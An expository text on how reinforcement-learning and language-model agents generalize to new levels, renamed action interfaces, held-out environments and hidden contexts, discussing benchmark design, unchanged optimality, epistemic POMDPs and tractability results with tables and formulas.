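In CaveFlyer, the agent would again have to find a route to a goal, this time by flying a starship through caves. But the ship rotates and then moves in the direction it faces, so an agent that had learned to steer the mouse would steer the ship badly. Procgen's standard test avoids this problem by using new levels of the same game.

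To see how a change of meaning affects a score, suppose a character stands in the middle of a corridor with a coin at one end. The screen shows where the coin is. Reaching the coin earns 1, and reaching the empty end earns 0 and ends the episode. A trained policy gets the coin in 95% of levels. At test time, the experimenter swaps the left and right buttons without announcing the change.

Let $\sigma$ be the operation that exchanges left and right. If $T$ is the original transition rule, the swapped game has the rule

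$$T_{\text{swap}}(x' \mid x, a) = T(x' \mid x, \sigma(a))$$

where $x$ is the current state, $x'$ is the next state and $a$ is the action. A policy's return in the swapped game is therefore the return that it would get in the original game if someone exchanged its outputs:

$$R_{\text{swap}}(\pi) = R(\sigma \circ \pi)$$

| Policy | Original game | Swapped game |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | 0.95 | 0.05 |
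| Trained policy with its outputs exchanged | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Random choice of direction | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The swapped game is no harder than the original, since the best attainable return is the same in both. The trained policy still locates the coin but then uses the wrong button. It scores far worse than random play, which it could not do if it had lost the ability to find the coin.

If the swap happened in only some levels, with nothing on the screen to reveal it, it would be a hidden context, and whether one policy could then do well in every level is a separate question. A policy with memory could detect the swap by pressing a button and watching which way the character moves. *Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested agents that learn in this way during the test, on classic tasks including CartPole and Mountain Car. The agents trained with observations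 and actions in their usual order, then were tested with both shuffled. A standard recurrent network failed, but an agent designed to work with any ordering lost no performance because it quickly learned the new order.

Training on shuffled controls does not always teach an agent to handle them. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (2023) used Algorithm Distillation, which imitates the learning histories of other agents, to train a network on data with permuted actions. The network coped with permuted actions no better than one trained on ordinary data. In *Breaking the Grid*, where the agents had no training on shuffled actuators, every method failed when the actuators were shuffled.

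### Text as an interface

A language model takes in and produces text, so its format fits any environment that can describe its state in words and interpret written commands. The same model can look for products in WebShop with the commands "search" and "click", then put a plate in a cupboard in ALFWorld, without any change to the network's inputs or outputs. The environment can also include an explanation of its commands in its text, which a Procgen game cannot do.

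In principle, a language-model agent can handle a change of controls by reading the new instructions. Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this across 16 environments in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*. They renamed the actions but kept the tasks, the effects of the actions and the descriptions of those effects the same. One version replaced each name with a synonym, such as "press" for "click", and another replaced it with a meaningless symbol. The table gives scores on WebShop. The AgentLM models had been trained to imitate recorded episodes from WebShop and other environments, while the researchers did not train the GPT models this way.

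| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM, middle size | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM, largest | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The middle-sized AgentLM appears better at shopping than GPT-3.5 with the original names, but it fails almost completely when they are replaced with synonyms. The transcripts show why. After "click" became "press", an AgentGym-trained agent kept writing "click", even when the environment's responses listed only "find" and "press" as valid. GPT-5-mini's failure with symbols suggests that renaming can also cause failures in a model that has not trained on the old names.

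Renaming actions does not always make scores collapse. Gu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B on recorded episodes from a different collection, which raised its WebShop score from 10.8 to 86.4. In two tests with renamed actions, it scored 80.4 and 84.7. On SciWorld's simulated science tasks, the same kind of training raised the model's score from 60.1 to 86.2, but renaming lowered it to 67.1 and 59.5. The model therefore kept much of its improvement on WebShop when actions were renamed, but lost much of it on SciWorld.

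They also measured how strongly agents prefer familiar names by offering both the old and the new name for every action. If an agent uses the old names $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ times and the new ones $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ times in task $k$, its interface reliance over $K$ tasks is

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln\frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)} + 1}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)} + 1}\right)$$

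A reliance of 1 means the agent has no preference between the old and new names. The largest AgentLM had a reliance of 9.91 on ALFWorld, but when only new names were available, its score fell only from 50 to 45 with synonyms and to 35 with symbols. On WebShop its reliance was 0.93, but its score fell from 50.2 to nearly zero. An agent's choice between two names therefore doesn't reliably predict how well it will do with the new name alone, and experimenters who want to measure this should remove the old names.

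### When the interface hides the skill

AgentLM's results don't show whether the model had lost the ability to shop or only the ability to express it. Tajdini, Kaur and Qi (2026), in *One Task, Many Interfaces*, provide good evidence that it could still shop. The smallest AgentLM scored 78.9 on WebShop with the usual action names and 5.5 with "find" and "press". They then placed a translator between the model and the environment that replaced the action names with neutral labels such as "function_01" everywhere, including in earlier turns of the conversation. The same model, with no further training, scored 75.7. Gu and colleagues had measured only 2.4 for this model with meaningless symbols, so how a tester renames the actions seems to matter a great deal.

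Tajdini and colleagues also tested the model on the text version of the button swap, in which the "search" action clicks and the "click" action searches. Its score fell to zero. Training it to behave consistently under different neutral names raised its score to 76.0 when the actions were called "find" and "press", but it still scored zero with the swapped names. Misleading names apparently hurt performance more than unfamiliar ones.

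Training reward cannot reveal this weakness, because if the names never change in training, a policy that reads the descriptions and one that looks for a familiar name make the same calls and earn the same reward. Tajdini and colleagues found the effect after reinforcement learning as well. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 3,920 examples of calling software tools and tested it on 2,501 others. Its accuracy on unmodified tests rose from 63.7% to 73.3%. In a harder version, they added a cheaper or faster equivalent of the correct tool under a new name, and the request was for the better option. Accuracy there rose only from 24.2% to 29.3%. When they replaced all the names with neutral labels, the trained model reached 46.0% on the harder version, so the familiar names had been leading it to choose the worse tool. After the same training, a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 84.8% on both the unmodified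 tests and the harder version.

Varying the interface in training helps, but an agent may learn another shortcut. When the researchers added one near-duplicate tool to each training example without shuffling the list, the model learned to choose tools by their position. It chose correctly 70.8% of the time when the right tool came first and 16.5% of the time when the costlier tool came first.

Whether an interface failure should count against an agent depends on the true measure. Tajdini and colleagues point out that companies combine tools from different suppliers and revise the tools' descriptions, so an agent that will work with such tools must handle new names. Scenarios with renamed tools then belong in the test, and a low score on them is correct. If the agent will only ever use one fixed set of tools, or if there will always be a translator between the agent and its tools, a low score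 on these scenarios would understate how useful the agent is.

### The computer as a common workspace

Text makes the formats match, but each environment still has its own commands. Another option is to give the agent a computer and present every task as files on it. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used a virtual computer with only three tools, one to run commands, one to edit files and one to declare the task finished. The agent finds any documents in a folder and writes its answer to a file. They used this setup for mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine, long documents and instruction following, and later for software engineering.

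On the same mathematics problems, GPT-5 scored 87.8 when it answered directly and 97.9 with the computer. The computer lets a model run calculations, so this increase reflects more than a change of format. The score of Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 46.0 to 32.5 with the computer. Across the six domains, it averaged 23.7 turns per task, nearly twice as many as the stronger models, and seldom used the computer productively.

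Qwen3-4B's score of 32.5 with the computer understates its ability in mathematics. Cheng and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train it on general questions about documents that it had to find among the files. Its mathematics score with the computer rose to 53.3, and its average number of turns fell to 7.0. Its score without the computer rose less, from 46.0 to 51.0. When the model was instead trained on the same questions without the computer, it scored only 33.1 with it. Most of the 20.8-point improvement therefore seems to have come from learning to use the workspace, although the model also became somewhat better at mathematics.

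How a task is presented can also affect the scores of stronger models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 60.5 on questions about long documents when the documents were in its prompt and it answered directly. With the computer, it scored 61.8 when the documents were in files but 11.9 when they were still in the prompt. The model could answer many of these questions in the other two setups, so the score of 11.9 greatly understates its ability.

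### Held-out tasks and held-out environments

Once agents can run in many environments, an experimenter can hold out either tasks or whole environments. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* gives formal definitions. Let environment $e_i$ have a set of tasks $\mathcal{T}_i$. For a test on held-out tasks, the experimenter divides each set in two,

$$\mathcal{T}_i = \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{train}} \cup \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{val}}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{train}} \cap \mathcal{T}_i^{\text{val}} = \emptyset$$

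and the agent meets new tasks with familiar commands, rules and kinds of observation. For a test on held-out environments, the experimenter divides the environments themselves, so that no environment used for scoring appears in training.

Unseen levels in Procgen and new shopping requests in WebShop are held-out tasks. Good scores on them support claims about more levels of the same game or more requests in the same store. A claim about new environments in general requires a sample of environments, and thousands of tasks from four environments give a sample size of only four. The environments must also be new to the agent, which is hard to guarantee for a language model whose training data may include descriptions of public benchmarks.

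### Training in one environment and testing in four others

*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* compares the two kinds of test directly. The researchers trained a separate copy of two language models, the three-billion and seven-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, in each of five environments. They tested every copy in all five, on tasks it had not trained on. Besides WebShop, ALFWorld and BabyAI, the environments were SearchQA, where the agent answers questions with a search engine, and TextCraft, where it crafts items from *Minecraft*.

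The table shows how training changed the seven-billion-parameter model's scores, in points. Each row is one training environment, and the figures on the diagonal are for held-out tasks in that environment.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training (score) | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | +57.9 | +2.1 | +7.1 | −2.4 | +12.2 |
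| SearchQA | +18.5 | +14.9 | +1.6 | −9.8 | +13.3 |
| TextCraft | +9.7 | +1.0 | +47.3 | +4.9 | +11.0 |
| ALFWorld | +5.7 | −1.6 | +2.5 | +65.4 | +5.9 |
| BabyAI | −18.3 | −1.8 | +5.6 | +1.6 | +21.8 |

Training in one environment raised the score in a different one in 15 of the 20 pairings, but the average change was only 3.4 points, compared with 41.5 in the environment where the model trained. The smaller model improved in 13 of 20 pairings, by an average of 3.3 points. The test sets contained between 90 and 400 tasks, so changes of a point or two could easily be chance.

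The largest improvement in another environment came from training on SearchQA and testing on WebShop. Both have a "search" command and require a good query. In one example from the study, the untrained model pasted the whole shopping request into the search bar and got many irrelevant products. After SearchQA training, it searched for the key details and found the right item. Such an improvement is expected when environments overlap in both meaning and content.

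The largest drop in performance was on WebShop after BabyAI training, and the researchers attribute it to the interface. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step and WebShop does not, and they argue that the model came to depend on the list. Their sequential training experiments are consistent with this. A model trained on WebShop and then BabyAI still scored 86.38 on WebShop, so BabyAI training did not hurt its performance there once it knew WebShop's commands.

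This explanation is hard to reconcile with the smaller model's result. That model trained in BabyAI with the same lists of actions, yet its WebShop score rose from 15.30 to 28.36. If the lists alone caused the harm, both models' scores should have fallen. Dependence on the list may still partly explain the larger model's result, but the study did not test this by removing the list from BabyAI and retraining.

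The researchers attribute poor transfer to ALFWorld and SearchQA to strict rules about valid commands and infrequent feedback. This explanation has a similar weakness, because TextCraft has both properties by their own classification, yet the larger model improved there after training in any of the other four environments. ALFWorld does have an additional obstacle, because it answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives an agent no clue about what to write instead.

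An average over four environments is also very imprecise. After BabyAI training, the larger model's average change across the four test environments was −3.2 points. If these environments were a random sample from a larger collection, a 95% interval for the average change over that collection would run from about −20 to +13 points. It is therefore unclear from these data whether BabyAI training would help or harm in a typical new environment.

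### Which training environments transfer best

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* examines what makes a good training environment when the designer does not know where the agent will work. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B for 150 steps in one of WebShop, ALFWorld, SciWorld and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, then scored it in the other three. They repeated each run with three random seeds. The table gives success rates in percent for the experiments that covered all four environments.

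| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | 82.5 | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | 67.0 | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 49.8 | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | 38.2 |

Every score outside the training environment fell, whereas most rose in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* The starting models probably account for some of the difference. Llama-3.1-8B at first had almost no success on WebShop or SciWorld, so its scores there had almost no room to fall. The researchers therefore gave it some reinforcement learning on WebShop, then had it imitate episodes from WebShop, ALFWorld and SciWorld. Of the four environments, this preparation left out only Sokoban. The scores on the others mostly reflect how much the model forgot, and give little evidence of how it would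 do in an environment it had never seen.

SciWorld training did the least damage, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. The researchers relate this order to how much information the agent has to process and how much planning a task needs. They measure information by the average length of the text that describes the state, which was about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and about 2,900 to 3,100 in the others. They measure planning by the average length of an episode, with failures counted as the maximum of 50 steps. This average was 33.9 steps in WebShop and between 42.0 and 44.0 in the others. Only SciWorld and Sokoban are fairly high on both measures. With four environments and two properties, many other explanations would fit equally well, and the researchers call the evidence "indicative rather than conclusive".

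Their conclusion that realism matters little rests partly on a small advantage on SciWorld, where the model scored 13.0% after training on Sokoban and 10.0% after training on ALFWorld. Both scores were below the model's 18.0% before training. When the researchers doubled the Sokoban training to 300 steps, so that it improved the Sokoban score more than ALFWorld training had improved the ALFWorld score, the SciWorld score fell to 9.7%, slightly below the 10.0% from ALFWorld training. On WebShop, Sokoban training remained ahead, at 36.9% against 30.5%.

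An experiment that changed the environments themselves gives stronger evidence about whether the amount of information matters. In about half of the training episodes, the researchers added irrelevant text to the state descriptions, such as a remark that the wall is blue, and left the tasks, commands and rewards unchanged. A model trained on WebShop with this text scored 25.8% on ALFWorld, compared with 17.0% when trained without it, and also did better on Sokoban and SciWorld. The benefits were smaller after training in ALFWorld or Sokoban. Irrelevant text makes the descriptions longer, but it also gives the model practice in ignoring distractions, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding useful information would have the same effect.

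Step-by-step reasoning made a larger difference in some cases. The researchers repeated the ALFWorld training with a model that wrote only its actions and no reasoning. It improved by 51.3 points on ALFWorld, compared with 60.6 for the model that reasoned, but it succeeded at only 1.0% of WebShop tasks instead of 30.5%. In the runs that began without the imitation stage, leaving out the reasoning raised the ALFWorld score slightly but lowered the WebShop score from 15.2% to 0.8%, so a test on held-out ALFWorld tasks would have favoured the model that failed almost every WebShop task.

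## Whether one policy can be best in every scenario

A low held-out score normally counts against the agent or its training method. But sometimes no policy could have scored much higher, because two scenarios look identical to the agent and need different actions. Irpan and Song proposed a rule for keeping such cases out of benchmarks, which they call the principle of unchanged optimality: some single policy should be optimal in every training and test scenario. If $R_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in scenario $\theta$, there must be a policy $\pi^*$ with

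$$R_\theta(\pi^*) = \max_{\pi} R_\theta(\pi) \quad \text{for every scenario } \theta$$

Supervised learning meets this condition almost automatically. A classifier's loss on a picture depends only on its answer for that picture, so one function can give the best answer for every picture, which minimises each loss and therefore the average. A conflict would arise only if the same picture had two correct labels, and Irpan and Song point out that a picture can't be both a dog and a cat.

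Some reinforcement-learning benchmarks satisfy the principle too. CoinRun's random background textures change the image but not the best move. If a seed sets only where a simulated robot starts, a policy that is optimal from every starting position is optimal for every seed. The principle may fail when the seed determines something the agent cannot see. In the earlier example of a jump with a hidden landing place, jumping is best in half of the levels and stopping to look is best in the rest.

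### A robot that cannot sense gravity

Irpan and Song's counterexample uses robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The experimenter varies gravity between scenarios, but the robot observes only the positions and velocities of its joints. Gravity is a hidden context because it affects how velocities change over time, which cannot be seen in a single observation. A policy without memory therefore responds the same way to the same observation in low and high gravity, although the best actions differ.

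Suppose the robot has to hop onto a ledge and can push off softly, moderately or hard. Low and high gravity are equally likely.

| Policy | Low gravity | High gravity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft push | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Moderate push | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hard push | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Right push for the gravity | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A robot without memory cannot follow the policy in the last row. Of the other three, the moderate push has the highest average, but it is not the best choice in either scenario. A robot that scores 0.7 has learned perfectly, even though a score of 1.0 is possible in each scenario separately.

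For a trained policy $\hat{\pi}$ with true average $J(\hat{\pi})$, the distance from the best return in each scenario has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi} R_\theta(\pi)\Big] - J(\hat{\pi}) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\pi} R_\theta(\pi)\Big] - \max_{\pi} J(\pi)}_{\text{cost of the hidden context}} + \underbrace{\max_{\pi} J(\pi) - J(\hat{\pi})}_{\text{shortfall of the trained policy}}$$

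For the robot with the moderate push, the first part is 0.3 and the second is zero. The first part is zero if one policy is optimal in every scenario. Otherwise, a tester who knows only the robot's score and the best return in each scenario cannot tell how much of the distance better training could remove.

Hidden context also makes small training sets more misleading. If the designer draws four training scenarios, at least three have the same gravity in 10 of the 16 equally likely draws. The push that suits those three then has a training average of at least 0.75, so training selects it over the moderate push, although its true average is only 0.5. With 100 training scenarios this almost never happens. Irpan and Song describe the general pattern that training on a few scenarios tends to produce a policy suited to those scenarios, and adding more moves the policy towards a compromise.

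They accept that a compromise may be good enough for a designer who wants one robust policy. But a tester who takes 0.7 as evidence of poor learning has misunderstood the task.

### Specialists and a generalist in CARL

Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) prove in *Contextualize Me* that if two scenarios share their states and actions, either one policy is optimal in both or the optimal policies choose different actions in at least one state. In their example, an action leads to a state with a reward of 10 in the first scenario. In the second, the same action leads to a different state, with a reward of only 1. In the third, it leads to the same state as in the first, but the reward there is 1. A policy that sees only the current state, and not the context, has to treat all three scenarios alike. A policy that is optimal in every scenario is therefore guaranteed to exist only if it receives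 the context as well as the state.

They also built CARL (Context-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning), a library that adds adjustable contexts to familiar test problems. It has 145 adjustable features, such as gravity, friction and the mass of an object, and nearly all of them change the dynamics. They use CARL to measure the left-hand side of the equation above, which they call the optimality gap. They estimate the best return in each context by training an agent in that context alone.

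One experiment used the pole-balancing task CartPole with 64 pole lengths, drawn from between half and one and a half times the standard length. The researchers trained one generalist on all 64 lengths in rotation, without telling it the length, and a separate specialist on each. On those same lengths, the specialists scored at least 30 points more on average, and the generalist completed about 40% fewer episodes. Results were similar for Pendulum, where the agent swings a rod upright, but the difference was smaller.

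Overfitting does not explain this gap, because the generalist had trained on every length in the test. The hidden length may not explain it either. Learning 64 versions of a task together can be harder than learning one, so the generalist may have fallen short of the best policy that ignores length. The Pendulum results support this explanation. When Benjamins and colleagues told the agent the rod's length, its average score did not change meaningfully, so missing information was probably not its main problem. However, this comparison is imprecise because some Pendulum runs failed altogether.

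### Showing the context, adding memory and allowing adaptation

Irpan and Song discuss three ways to give the agent the missing information. Each changes what a test score measures.

| Repair | What the policy can use | What the test measures |
|---|---|---|
| None | the current observation | how well one compromise works on average |
| Show the context | the observation and the gravity setting | how well the agent uses a correct description of a new scenario |
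| Add memory | everything observed so far in the episode | how well the agent identifies the scenario while acting |
| Allow adaptation | practice in the test scenario, which changes the policy | how good the policy becomes after that practice |

*Contextual Intelligence* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a simple example of why a policy should be shown the context. The context $c$ and the action $a$ are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally likely, every policy that cannot see $c$ averages 0.5. A policy that sees $c$ can always choose the opposite value and earn 1.

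Showing the agent the context guarantees that some policy is optimal in every scenario, but training may still fail to find it. Benjamins and colleagues added the context to the agent's observations. On a simulated walker in fluids of varying thickness, this made training faster and more stable and reduced failures in testing. Only the agent that received just the changing feature, rather than the full list of settings, avoided a large drop in test performance. In CartPole with varying pole length and gravity, the agent that received no context did much better. Benjamins and colleagues suspect that the effects of pole length and gravity cancel out, so the agent has little need for the extra inputs.

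Biedenkapp calls this simple method "no silver bullet" and describes alternatives, such as a second network that reads the context and sets the weights of the policy network. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) proposes a method for agents that have seen too few contexts. It uses a linear approximation of how rewards and dynamics change near a training context to generate artificial experience for nearby contexts. This should work for gravity if small changes have small, smooth effects, but it has no obvious use for level seeds, because neighbouring seeds can generate completely different levels.

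A robot without a gravity sensor can use memory instead, because two successive velocities reveal an acceleration. Irpan and Song cite a robot policy with a recurrent network that learned to encode the physical settings in its internal state. In theory, the agent needs only a belief, which is a probability for each context given the history $H_t$ so far:

$$b_t(c) = P(c \mid H_t)$$

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (2025) notes that the hidden-context problem becomes fully observed if the state includes this belief. The paper's agents learned an averaged policy, much like the moderate push, when they had no way to separate the contexts.

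Memory does not always restore unchanged optimality. Suppose the hopping robot can make a small test hop that reveals the gravity but lowers its score by 0.05. It then chooses the right push and scores 0.95 in both scenarios, compared with 0.7 without memory. But a robot built only for low gravity would skip the test hop and score 1.0 there. A single policy with memory can match the specialized policy in every scenario only if it can identify the scenario without lowering its score.

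A transformer that stores its whole history needs more memory as the task gets longer. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) instead looks for policies that adapt to held-out tasks while keeping their memory of the task within a fixed number of bytes. The network's weights do not change during the test.

With the third repair, they do. In the simplest version, the agent starts with weights $\phi$, practises in the test scenario and takes one step of size $\eta$ in the direction that raises its return there. The designer then looks for starting weights that maximise

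$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[R_\theta\big(\pi_{\phi + \eta \nabla_\phi R_\theta(\pi_\phi)}\big)\Big]$$

The starting policy may be poor in every scenario as long as one adaptation step makes it good. This test favours fast learners, as the Sonic contest did, and is no longer zero-shot.

Ye, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL*, argue that good test performance requires some practice in the target environment. They prove that with enough practice, earlier training in other environments helps by at most a constant factor. When practice is limited, earlier training can help much more. This is a reason to report how much practice a test allows, but zero-shot tests are still useful because many users cannot let the agent practise.

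### Unsure which world it is in

A gravity sensor would solve the hopping robot's problem. But Ghosh and colleagues argue that an agent trained on a few scenarios has a similar problem even if it can observe everything about its current state. Many possible worlds fit the training data but differ on new scenarios, and the data don't determine which one the agent is in.

Let $D$ be the training data and $M$ a possible world, meaning a complete rule for how every scenario works. Bayes' rule turns prior beliefs about worlds into a posterior $P(M \mid D)$. If the prior is correct, the expected test return of a policy is

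$$\mathbb{E}\big[J_M(\pi) \mid D\big] = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\big[J_M(\pi)\big]$$

The right-hand side is the return in an imaginary problem where each episode takes place in one world drawn from the posterior, and the agent does not know which one. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem the epistemic POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process), where "epistemic" refers to the agent's lack of knowledge. The best policy for this problem also has the highest expected test return.

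Their clothing-guessing game illustrates the argument. The agent sees the whole picture and has at most 20 guesses to name the item, losing a point for each wrong guess. If it knew the labelling rule, it would always be right on the first guess and would need neither memory nor randomness. After training on 10,000 pictures, it is still unsure how the rule applies to some new ones.

Suppose that, given the agent's training, a new picture has a 60% chance of being a coat, a 30% chance of being a dress and a 10% chance of being a shirt. The expected scores of four strategies are as follows.

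| Strategy | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Guess "coat" every time | −8.0 |
| Pick one of the three at random each time | −2.0 |
| Pick at random with the best fixed probabilities | −1.7 |
| Guess coat, then dress, then shirt | −0.5 |

An agent that always guesses "coat" loses nothing 60% of the time and 20 points otherwise, so it averages $-0.4 \times 20 = -8$. An agent that instead tries coat, then dress, then shirt loses one point if the item is a dress and two if it is a shirt, so it averages $-(0.3 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2) = -0.5$. The two strategies score the same on pictures the agent already knows, so training does not favour the second. Better recognition helps, but an agent that is right 95% of the time and repeats its mistakes still loses an average of one point per picture.

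An agent without memory cannot rule out labels it has already tried, so its best strategy is to randomize its guesses. If it guesses label $y$ with probability $q_y$ and that label is correct, it makes an average of $1/q_y - 1$ wrong guesses first, ignoring the limit of 20. If $p_y$ is the chance that $y$ is correct, the expected loss is smallest when $q_y$ is proportional to $\sqrt{p_y}$. For the picture above, that means guessing coat 47% of the time, dress 33% and shirt 19%. The square root gives unlikely labels more weight than their probabilities would, because an agent that almost never tries a label loses many points when that label is correct.

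This explains why the general-purpose randomness discussed earlier is an unreliable remedy. The right amount of randomness depends on how unsure the agent is about its current scenario. In a maze like those it trained on, it should walk straight to the exit, but in an unfamiliar one it may need to try several directions. A bonus for unpredictable moves encourages the same randomness in both. Ghosh and colleagues prove that policies trained with such a bonus can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy for the imaginary problem.

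They also prove that the best policy may choose actions that are not optimal in any of the possible worlds. In their example of a robot zookeeper, going straight to the otters beats looking through the windows in any particular zoo, but looking is sensible for a robot that doesn't know where the otters are. But if one policy is optimal in every world the posterior allows, the agent can follow it and ignore its uncertainty. This is the principle of unchanged optimality applied to possible worlds.

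Computing the posterior exactly is impossible for a game such as those in Procgen, so their method, LEEP, approximates it. It makes four random resamples of the training levels and trains a PPO policy on each. A penalty discourages each policy $\pi_i$ from straying too far from the combined policy

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\max_i \pi_i(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \max_i \pi_i(a' \mid s)}$$

which keeps open any action that at least one of the four considers promising.

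Ghosh and colleagues compared LEEP with ordinary PPO on four Procgen games, using 200 training levels and five random seeds. LEEP had clearly higher test returns on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball and about the same return on BigFish, where its results varied less between seeds. Its generalisation gap was smaller in all four games. With only 50 training mazes, LEEP avoided the decline that left PPO performing worse than a random policy. Four policies trained without LEEP's penalty also beat PPO on Maze, but by less than LEEP did, so the improvement did not come only from training several networks.

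These results support the theory only indirectly. The researchers chose games with large known gaps, and four resamples only crudely approximate all possible worlds. The combined policy also has no memory, so it can hedge between moves but cannot try alternatives in turn, as the best guesser does.

More training scenarios reduce this kind of uncertainty because they rule out possible worlds. They do not help the hopping robot in the same way, because gravity really does vary and stays hidden however many scenarios the robot has trained in. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), which builds on the epistemic POMDP to train agents from recorded data, draws a similar distinction. It assumes a single unknown environment, whereas methods that learn to adapt usually assume a distribution of environments and so need changes before they can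 solve the epistemic problem.

### A shared best policy can still be too hard to find

Even if a benchmark satisfies unchanged optimality, finding the shared policy may take too long. In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) ask how similar scenarios must be for an algorithm to find a good general policy in reasonable time. In their model, all scenarios share the same states and actions, and each episode has $H$ steps and a return between 0 and 1.

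If rewards differ between scenarios by at most $\xi_r$ per step and transition probabilities by at most $\xi_{tr}$, the return of any policy differs by at most

$$\xi_r H + \xi_{tr} H$$

When both differences are much smaller than $1/H$, the designer can solve one scenario and use the policy in all the others.

The problem becomes hard when the differences are around $1/H$. Malik and colleagues define a condition called Weak Proximity, which requires similar rewards and transitions and also a single policy that is nearly optimal from the starting state in every scenario. They then construct scenarios that satisfy it and make several further assumptions in the algorithm's favour. The shared policy is exactly optimal, the transitions are identical, an efficient algorithm can solve any scenario separately, and the learner may try any action in any state without having to travel there. Even so,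 finding a policy within 0.25 of the best average among simple linear policies takes on the order of

$$\min\{|A|^H,\ 2^d\}$$

trials, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ is how many numbers describe a state and action. With two actions, 60 steps and $d$ of at least 60, that is about $10^{18}$. Letting the agent adapt during the test does not avoid the difficulty, because learning how to adapt faster than an agent without training can take just as long.

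A fork in a path illustrates the difficulty. The left branch has one route that earns 1 in every scenario, while the right branch has a different route that earns 1 in each scenario. A learner that solves each scenario separately can earn 1 after turning either way, so it cannot learn from these solutions that it should turn left. It may have to search an enormous number of routes to find the one that works in every scenario.

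The sufficient condition, Strong Proximity, requires one policy that is nearly optimal from every state, including states it would never visit. The fork fails this condition because no single policy is best in every scenario after a right turn. Malik and colleagues give an algorithm that builds the policy one step at a time. At each step it samples scenarios, tries every action, estimates the best return available afterwards and keeps the action with the highest average. Under Strong Proximity, these averages are reliable because one policy can achieve all of those best returns. With 60 steps and two actions, about three million sampled scenarios per step are enough to come within 0.1 of the best average return with 95% confidence, if the shared policy is exactly optimal and the estimates are exact.

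The guarantee also requires all scenarios to share the same deterministic transitions. Malik and colleagues describe this as a toy setting and expect the necessary and sufficient condition to lie somewhere between the two. Their negative result covers the worst case, so typical benchmarks may still be tractable. CoinRun agents, for example, generalise well after training on enough levels. But a designer can't conclude that training should have succeeded just because the scenarios are similar and share a best policy.

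Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, extend the theory to agents that learn only from recorded episodes. They prove that if the episodes are not labeled by environment, the combined data look exactly like data from one "average" environment. A standard algorithm that learns a memoryless policy will then solve that average environment, which may be unlike any real one.

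The example has two equally likely environments and three actions. The records come from agents that already did well, so the upper and lower actions appear only where they earned 1. The middle action appears only where it earned 0. An algorithm trained on the combined records chooses between the upper and lower actions, which average 0 across the two environments. The middle action would have averaged 0.5.

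If the records do identify the environments, algorithms that give low estimates to poorly documented actions can come close to the best average policy. One of them has a shortfall of at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln \mathcal{N}}{n}} + \text{average uncertainty about the best policy's actions}$$

where $n$ is the number of environments and $\mathcal{N}$ measures how many different policies the agent could learn. More environments shrink the first term. The second shrinks only if the records show what happens when an agent takes the actions the best policy would take. Labels alone would not rescue the three-action example, because the records never show the middle action in the environment where it pays.

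## Uniformly drawn scenarios and the distribution that matters

The three-action example gave its two environments equal probability, and most benchmarks also weight their scenarios equally. Kirk and colleagues assume a uniform distribution over contexts unless otherwise specified. Uniform weights make every item count equally, but the designer still chooses the items, so the weighting is not necessarily neutral.

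### Lists, seeds and physical parameters

Each scenario on a finite list of $N$ has weight $1/N$, so whoever writes the list sets the weights. If a driving test has one scenario with rain and one with snow, rain counts for half of the score. If the designer splits the rainy scenario into light, moderate and heavy rain, rain counts for three quarters, although the actual weather has not changed.

If $g(s)$ is the level that a generator builds from seed $s$, and all $N$ seeds are equally likely, the probability of a level of type $A$ is

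$$P(A) = \frac{\text{number of seeds } s \text{ with } g(s) \text{ in } A}{N}$$

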